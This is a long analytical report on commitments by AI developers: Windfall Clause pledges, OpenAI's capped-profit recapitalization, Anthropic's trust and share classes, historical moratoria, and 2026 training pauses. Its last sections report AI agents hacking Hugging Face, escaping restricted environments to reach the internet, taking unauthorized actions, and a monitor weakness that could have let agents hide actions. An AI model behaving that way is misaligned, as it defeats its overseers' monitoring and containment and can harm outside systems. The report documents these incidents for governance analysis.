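*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, 2021) offers some theoretical support for a pledge that reduces the winner's prize. In its model, companies join more often when competition is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw even after they learn how capable their rivals are. But if a chief executive values control over donations as much as profit, the pledge does not reduce the prize.

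### What people in AI have promised so far

As of October 2026, no major AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The most similar large pledges come from individuals. All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), which cites an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder. On that estimate, their combined pledge was worth about $21 billion in January.

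If the estimate reflected Anthropic's earlier valuation of $183 billion, the founders together owned about 14% of the company and had promised to give away shares worth about 11% of it. That 11% is close to the share of profits that a company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe under the Windfall Clause, and the founders' promise does not depend on a windfall. But there is no public record of them signing a contract that would let anyone else enforce it.

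Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, and the company is matching their donations (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*). Some of the gifts have reportedly gone into donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives assets to a charity and gets the tax benefit immediately, but can take years to recommend where the money should go. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most people who become rich from AI will probably choose these funds. A gift to one is much more secure than a promise because the donor cannot take the money back, but the intended beneficiaries usually cannot make the fund pay out.

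The Windfall Trust would receive the money that companies pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, describes it as a fund that belongs to all of humanity and in which everyone has a share. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the fund would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually extend it to others. However, the trust cannot make any company contribute. A company that calls for a public fund does not oblige anyone, including itself, to pay until it signs a contract or a legislature passes a law.

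O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an alternative to such pledges, a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give people dividends and votes that they could not sell. People could benefit without waiting for a windfall. However, buying a meaningful stake would be extremely expensive, and company boards commonly have defences against anyone who acquires more than about 10–15% of the shares.

### The Giving Pledge after fifteen years

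The Giving Pledge gives some idea of what happens to promises that nobody can enforce. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death, but the organizers do not check whether they do.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, used public records to check whether signers had kept their promise to give away at least half their wealth. They calculated each signer's donations as a share of donations plus remaining wealth. Of the living Americans who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had reached half, with about $4.8 billion given away and $2.9 billion left. Among the 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the promise, or nine if the researchers counted Chuck Feeney separately, as their figures suggest. Feeney gave away his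 whole fortune of $8 billion before he died.

This record looks slightly worse than it is, because living signers have not missed a deadline. Collins and colleagues also want to change how America taxes wealth, and they work for a think tank that The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes as progressive. But the results for signers who have died are harder to excuse, though some of their estates are still being settled.

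Many of the living signers have gained wealth faster than they have given it away. The combined wealth of the 32 original signers who are still billionaires has grown by 283% since 2010, or about 9% a year. This figure leaves out seven signers who dropped below a billion dollars largely because of their donations. AI fortunes might grow even faster. If the value of a founder's shares doubled every year, the founder could give away a quarter of them annually and still become 50% richer each time. The Windfall Clause has an advantage here because it requires the company to pay every year.

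Signers' donations have not always reached working charities either. About 80% of the $206 billion that the original signers donated went to private foundations, which donors often still control. Signing is also a weak indicator of generosity. Buffett has given away 30% of his wealth, while George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76%, according to Fortune (2026).

### Letting the beneficiaries revise a pledge

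These promises differ greatly in who can change them.

| Promise | When it falls due | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Every year in which profits are high enough | The distributor | The company and the distributor together |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | No published date | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | The founders |
| Gift to a donor-advised fund | The donor has already given the assets | The fund owns the assets | The fund, which usually follows the donor's advice |
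| Giving Pledge | The signer's death at the latest | Nobody | The signer |

The Windfall Clause comes closest to giving the beneficiaries a revision right, but only if the distributor really represents them. A pledge that they could revise would need several features:

- An independent recipient: the distributor exists before the windfall, and the company does not appoint its board.
- Assets in advance: a trustee already holds shares for the beneficiaries, with protection against later share issues that would shrink their part.
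- Information: the distributor can inspect the accounts of the company and all its subsidiaries, so that it can check what they owe.
- A right to sue: beneficiaries can go to court if the company does not pay or the distributor does not act, and a fund set aside at signing pays their lawyers.
- Consent to changes: the company and the distributor cannot reduce the pledge without the approval of a body that the beneficiaries elect.
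- Control over spending: the beneficiaries can regularly change who gets the money and what it is for.

The beneficiaries could decide alone how to spend the money, but changing the formula that sets the amount should also require the company's agreement, because no company would sign if they could raise its rate whenever they liked. An independent panel could settle disputes if, for example, gross world product no longer measured the economy well.

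Electing people to represent all of humanity would be difficult, and future generations could not vote. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that international organizations could have some influence over the spending. This would give a say even to governments that represent their citizens poorly, so it would be safer to let individuals challenge decisions in court too.

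## Capped returns and mission locks at AI developers

The Windfall Clause would bind a company by contract without changing its ownership. In 2019, OpenAI built a similar promise into its ownership structure by combining a capped return with a mission lock. A capped return limits what investors may earn and sends the excess to another purpose. A mission lock is a legal structure meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had removed the cap, and the mission lock had survived largely because two state officials insisted on it.

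### The bargain of 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that relied on donations. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds. Returns above the limits would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the for-profit, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

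Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of a company worth $1 billion, and later share sales halved the stake to 0.5%. The investor's limit is $1 billion. The point at which the cap starts to matter is:

Total payout to owners = value at investment × limit ÷ fraction of the stake left = $1 billion × 100 ÷ ½ = $200 billion

If the company paid its owners $1 trillion, the stake would earn $5 billion without the cap, so the cap would send $4 billion to the nonprofit. A lower cap does not necessarily take effect sooner. Someone who invested at a valuation of $100 billion with a cap of 10 times their investment would reach it only after $1 trillion of payouts, even if their stake never shrank.

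The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The nonprofit that would receive returns above the cap also controlled the company that owed them, which put it in a stronger position than the distributor that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. But that control also allowed the nonprofit's directors to agree to give those returns up.

### From a rising cap to no cap

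According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had agreed that the limits on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment becomes about 620 times by 2035 and about 9,500 times by 2050. A stake below its limit in 2025 would never reach it unless the stake grew by more than 20% a year. A stake worth 50 times the original investment in 2025 and growing by 40% a year would reach a fixed limit of 100 times in about two years, and the rising limit in about four and a half.

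OpenAI next planned to drop both the cap on returns and the nonprofit's control. In October 2024, before it had secured these changes, it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, later reserved the right to reduce a much larger investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

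In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable programmes, but it would no longer oversee the business.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news of the plan emerged. Under Delaware law, she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings attributes this to pressure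 from the two offices. OpenAI also credited its talks with civic leaders, and former employees had campaigned against the plan, so it is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

OpenAI did not keep the cap after the reversal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when a single developer might dominate AGI but did not in a world with many strong developers. This argument is only partly convincing, because if competition keeps profits ordinary, the cap will never take effect and investors have little to gain from removing it. A better argument for removal is that capped stakes are complicated, which makes them harder to value and sell even if the cap never takes effect.

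On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced the old ownership claims with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft, which renegotiated its AGI clause at the same time, received about 27%. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

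The nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the old limits for a share of all profits. If, for example, the limits for all investors and employees had totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit was paid last, it would have received nothing until the company had paid them that much.

| Total the company ever pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
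| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. If the only possible outcomes were $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the old arrangement would be worth more to the nonprofit on average if the larger outcome had at least a 4% chance. The annual increases would have weakened the nonprofit's old claim, since limits rising 20% a year double in less than four years.

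OpenAI's argument is mainly about timing. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, values the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and stresses that the foundation now has a way to obtain large resources before AGI arrives. He announced that it would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work that helps society withstand AI's risks. Under the caps, the foundation might have received nothing for decades, and money for protective research is less useful if it arrives after the danger has passed or the damage is done.

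Critics reply that the nonprofit sold its claim on the outcome it was founded for, since the bottom row of the table is roughly what success at building AGI would look like financially. They also doubt that the nonprofit bargained hard, because nearly all its directors also sat on the for-profit's board. The foundation can recover part of the excess through a right to additional shares when the company's valuation passes a milestone. OpenAI describes that milestone as a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years, which from the 2025 valuation of $500 billion means roughly $5 trillion. If an intelligence explosion happens in the early 2030s, the profits could go to others long before the 15 years are up.

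Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. Most charities would prefer the foundation's new stake because it is safer, but one whose purpose is to prepare for those outcomes had unusually good reasons to keep the riskier claim.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments about control and safety:

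- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes and even halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
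- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These conditions are far stronger than what OpenAI proposed in 2024. Taylor acknowledges that the talks with both offices led to several changes and believes they left OpenAI better off. Bonta also secured a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, which keeps its charitable assets under his jurisdiction.

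The conditions still leave much discretion to the people who run OpenAI. If the foundation has only two directors who do not also run the company, the others will usually review their own decisions. Somebody also has to decide which questions count as safety questions, because directors have to ignore the effect on profits only for those. A choice between using computing power for safety tests and using it for a new product could count as a safety question or a business question.

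The committee's strongest stated power is to halt a release, but during an intelligence explosion the most dangerous system might be one that OpenAI uses internally for research and never releases. Advance notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not the power to veto.

### OpenAI since the recapitalization

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued to challenge its move away from its nonprofit origins. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had brought his claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose too late, and the judge adopted this finding two days later. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, under the verdict form, jurors were not to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose if they found the claims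 late.

The court therefore neither approved nor condemned the restructuring. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal immediately, but the judge had not granted one when Mondaq reported on the case. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims continue, and in July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

Time limits make a mission especially hard to enforce when it changes in small steps. The early steps may look harmless, and by the time a donor sees where they lead, it may be too late to challenge them. Musk also ran a competing developer, so even if he had won, the public would have been relying on a rival to defend its interests.

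OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. If that valuation includes the new money and the foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, while the value of that stake would have risen from $130 billion the previous October to about $190 billion. Dilution does not weaken the foundation's power to appoint directors, which does not depend on how many shares it owns.

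More dilution is likely. OpenAI may spend over $100 billion more than it takes in by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but set no date. A listing would bring in shareholders who never agreed to the original mission. It would also require OpenAI to publish far more about its finances and governance, which would help outsiders check whether the foundation really controls the company.

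The foundation has used its money more visibly than its control. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives as Wall Street Prepares* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it pledged $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI. There is no public record of the foundation removing a director against the company's wishes, or of its safety committee ordering a halt to a release. This could mean managers avoid proposals the committee would reject, or that the committee rarely disagrees with them. Publishing the committee's minutes or the reasons for its decisions would help outsiders tell which.

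### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, gave an outside body the power to choose directors and did not cap investors' returns. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and rules meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets the trust elect part of the board.

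The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to grow in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major decisions. Phasing in its power let the founders and investors see how the trust worked before it could elect a majority of the board, but left it weak in the company's early years.

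Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors cannot pack the trust, but the public also cannot replace trustees who become too close to the company. The trust also has no equivalent of Jennings. As a purpose trust, it has no beneficiaries who could sue, and under the 2023 design, only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce it.

By October 2026, the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, notes that one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie. The trust had to fill the vacant seat for its appointees to hold a majority.

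Anthropic's charter let the company convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. But the trust agreement, which sets the rules for amending the trust, is private. Anthropic said in 2023 that the agreement contained "failsafe" provisions letting a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing these majorities. If a few big investors held enough shares, they could abolish the trust whenever it opposed them.

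There is a reasonable case for such a provision, because the trust was untested and trustees who could never be overruled might have paralysed the company or pursued their own aims. Publishing the thresholds would have kept that safeguard and answered the objection.

### The founders' share

Anthropic changed the balance of control again before it sold shares to the public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve a special share for the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before a listing, sets out five classes of shares.

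| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally nothing |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

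The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that the trust can elect four of seven directors and that public investors cannot outvote either the trust or the founders.

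Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they decide by simple majority, four of the seven founders can settle any general shareholder vote. Together, the seven own about 13% of the company, based on the holdings listed in the article and the valuation at the offer price.

The new share protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors but makes that mission more dependent on the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He notes that the employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most say would then be those who have given up the most personal wealth. But they still work for the founders, and they may want the shares to rise in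 value so that their chosen causes receive more.

If this reading is right, the trust can withstand the founders only as long as the employees do not side with them. Employees can unite quickly behind a chief executive, as OpenAI's did during the November 2023 board crisis, when nearly all of them threatened to leave.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left and the Class F share has expired. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board would then split into three groups elected in different years for three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The filing also covers what happens if the trust's own share disappears. Directors would still have to follow the rules about Anthropic's public purpose, but no independent body would choose most of them. The founders' extra power is provisional, but powerful AI may arrive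 while they still control the company, in which case the trust would gain its full strength only after the main decisions had been made.

Even at full strength, the trust cannot give orders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so. The trust also does not lock company policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and it did not need to amend the trust to do so.

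Anthropic's need for capital may also put pressure on the arrangement. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases and has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If revenue falls short, it will have to raise more capital. New investors could then demand changes to its governance, as OpenAI's did in 2024, and the founders would have to choose between taking the money and keeping the structure.

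### xAI's change of legal status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. By May 2024 it had dropped this status, without the public dispute that surrounded OpenAI's plan. Musk was already suing OpenAI over its change of purpose. xAI has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which now operates the chatbot Grok.

xAI could do this easily because it had no nonprofit parent and no trust. In a benefit corporation without either, only shareholders can refuse to give up the public purpose. They are also usually the only people who can sue the directors for neglecting it. The legal status can help directors who want to put the mission before profits, since it protects them from some shareholder lawsuits, but it does not compel owners who have changed their minds.

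### Who could refuse an amendment

A mission lock is only as reliable as the party that can refuse to change it. In these cases, the party with a formal veto did not always decide the outcome.

| What the lock protected | Who could refuse a change | What the refusal depended on | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's claim above OpenAI's cap | The nonprofit's board, and the attorneys general | Willingness to turn down investors whose money OpenAI needed | Exchanged for shares |
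| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | The two attorneys general | Charity law, and officials prepared to use it | Still in force |
| The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors | The trustees, unless founders and employees overrule them | A private agreement, and employees willing to oppose the founders | Still in force |
| xAI's public purpose | Its shareholders, above all Musk | Musk's own commitment | Dropped |

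OpenAI's nonprofit board could have refused the 2024 plan, but supported it until attorneys general Jennings and Bonta intervened. Neither depended on OpenAI for a job or money, and both could have gone to court. They treated the cap as a financial asset and accepted a price for it, but they refused to let the nonprofit give up control. Voters elect both officials and may care more about jobs or tax revenue, so a future attorney general may take a different view.

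Anthropic's trustees are more specialized than a state official and can act without a lawsuit. But the agreement that gives them their power is private, and the people they are most likely to disagree with may be able to overrule them. Anthropic could strengthen the trust by publishing the agreement and requiring an independent outsider, such as a court, to approve any change that the trustees oppose. The approval requirement would also make mistakes in the trust's design slower to correct.

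Outside checks may also be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Jennings's review took just over a year, and OpenAI waited because it could not safely issue the new shares without her decision.

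## Moratoria adopted until more is known

A moratorium deliberately imposes the kind of wait that Jennings's review imposed on OpenAI. It suspends an activity for a set period or until somebody has answered a question about it, so the delay burdens the people who want to go ahead.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the White House paused funding for new "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious.

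- The activity suspended: new federal funding for these experiments. Researchers with private or foreign money could carry on.
- The question: whether the knowledge was worth the risk of an accident, and how officials should judge future proposals.
- Who answers it: a federal advisory board made recommendations, and the government took the final decision.
- What ends it: a new federal policy, for which the White House set no date.
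- The default: the money stays frozen until that policy exists.

Officials ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework under which experts would review the riskiest proposals. In May 2025, after years of argument over the origins of COVID-19, President Trump ordered a new pause on "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy.

Other moratoria have lasted anywhere from months to decades, often with little relation to what their makers announced.

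| Moratorium | Start | Stated end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | July 1974 | When scientists understood or could contain the hazards, with a meeting in early 1975 | February 1975 for most experiments |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 | A new federal policy | December 2017, though a new pause began in May 2025 |
| Growing genetically modified crops in Switzerland | November 2005 | November 2010 | None yet: parliament has extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030 |
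| Commercial whaling | 1985–86 season | None, but a review was due by 1990 | None yet |
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | May 1998 | The next ministerial conference | March 2026, after many renewals |

The Swiss case shows that a moratorium can continue after research has answered the question behind it. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetically modified crops, but parliament kept extending the ban. Few farmers wanted the crops and many shoppers distrusted them, so hardly anyone in Switzerland lost much by waiting.

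In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software and films, and set up a work programme to study online trade. Nearly 28 years later, they still disagreed about what the permanent rule should be. At their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they failed to renew the moratorium, and it expired for the first time, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

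Accounts differ about who was to blame. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, and that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. The advocacy group Third World Network blames the US for trying to make the moratorium permanent. Icso (2026), a US Chamber of Commerce official, confirms that American businesses wanted a permanent moratorium. Bloomberg's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the deadlock to disagreement over the length of the extension. Because the WTO decides by consensus, this disagreement was enough to end the moratorium.

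*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), from the research institute IISD, explains that no worldwide promise had replaced the moratorium by July. A smaller group of countries, including Canada, is trying to bring its own e-commerce agreement into force through interim arrangements, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

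### One pause that ended and one that did not

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

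About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA experiments. They did not yet know how dangerous the experiments were, so they sorted them by estimated risk and matched each class with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most work could then resume, while a few of the riskiest experiments stayed on hold. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers gained experience and the early fears came to look exaggerated.

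A weakness of the process was that most of the people who decided when to resume were scientists who wanted to do the research. They also left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and stopped some experiments at its universities until a panel of residents held its own inquiry.

The whaling moratorium also began as a response to uncertainty. Whalers had hunted several species almost to extinction, and scientists could not reliably estimate how many whales were left. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects on whale numbers by 1990 and to consider new limits.

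The commission's scientists did much of the work it had asked for, including developing a cautious method for calculating quotas, which the commission accepted in 1994. But it would not use the method until members had also agreed on inspections, and they never did. By then many governments opposed whaling even if it threatened no species, so better estimates of whale numbers could not change their minds. Setting new catch limits requires three quarters of the votes, so the limits did not change when members declared by 33 to 32 in 2006 that the moratorium was no longer necessary.

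Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so it could legally resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan remained a member and hunted whales under scientific research permits. In 2018, it proposed a return to commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission the following year. The moratorium's supporters had a majority by 2018, so the voting rule alone does not explain why the moratorium survived.

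People who think killing whales is wrong can reasonably call the whaling moratorium a success, and several species have recovered. But it failed as a provisional measure, because the review could not lead to a decision that enough members would accept.

The biologists had paused their own research and wanted to resume it, so they had a reason to find an answer quickly. Most members of the whaling commission had no whaling industry and lost nothing by waiting. The biologists were also asking about laboratory safety, where a partial answer was useful, while the whaling dispute became about whether people should kill whales at all. The scientists at Asilomar could lift most of the pause themselves, but the whaling review could only inform a vote that required a three-quarters majority.

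### Calls and promises to pause AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. During that time, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, including leading AI researchers and Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year. No major developer announced such a pause.

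Berg's letter had also lacked legal force and still worked, but Berg was addressing a small field in which most researchers depended on public grants and had few commercial rivals. The AI letter asked companies to give up an advantage over one another. Its boundary was also hard to check, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

A shorter statement from the same institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support would be enough. A government that adopted the prohibition would have to name a body to judge consensus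 and set a threshold for public support. Otherwise, opponents could block superintelligence indefinitely, however good the evidence became. Some signatories may want that, since they consider wrongly allowing superintelligence far worse than wrongly prohibiting it.

Anthropic made a narrower promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, and the company itself would judge whether they had. There is no public record of Anthropic pausing a training run under this promise, which it removed in February 2026. The company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, because it thinks that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace.

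The new condition limits the duty to cases where the company has the least to lose by pausing. The duty may also not apply often, because Amodei has since said that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The training pauses of 2026

Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training a few months later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a training method based on feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

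In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave a second reason, which was that early tests suggested its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own risk framework. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller ones. It stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research".

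Before resuming, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

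These measures were not enough. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and that OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

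OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

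Anthropic's first pause had a similar cause. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it halted some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. The second did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

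| Pause | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and for the largest run, evidence from smaller ones | Over |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions by agents during tests | Safer training environments | Over after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Repair of the weaknesses that attacking agents found | Over after 11 days |
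| Anthropic, from November | No incident | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | In force until at least January |

In every case, the company set the question, answered it and decided when to resume. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei promises to extend the current delay if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. But no outsider saw the original schedule, as the critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* stresses. The post accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as employees. They could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they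 saw.

The delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by less than its full length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones them by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and then begin the run with better ones.

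Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models to research more capable ones. According to Lifland, if the company did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. This wait is shorter but has a much larger effect, because it delays each new model's use in developing the next. But work on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

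### A one-month pause for a convention

All these pauses were meant to make particular systems safer. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025) instead imagines a pause for larger questions, such as who should own space resources and what rights AI systems should have. The country that leads in AI would stop frontier development for a month as an intelligence explosion began. In a related example, it would invite representatives of all countries to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI.

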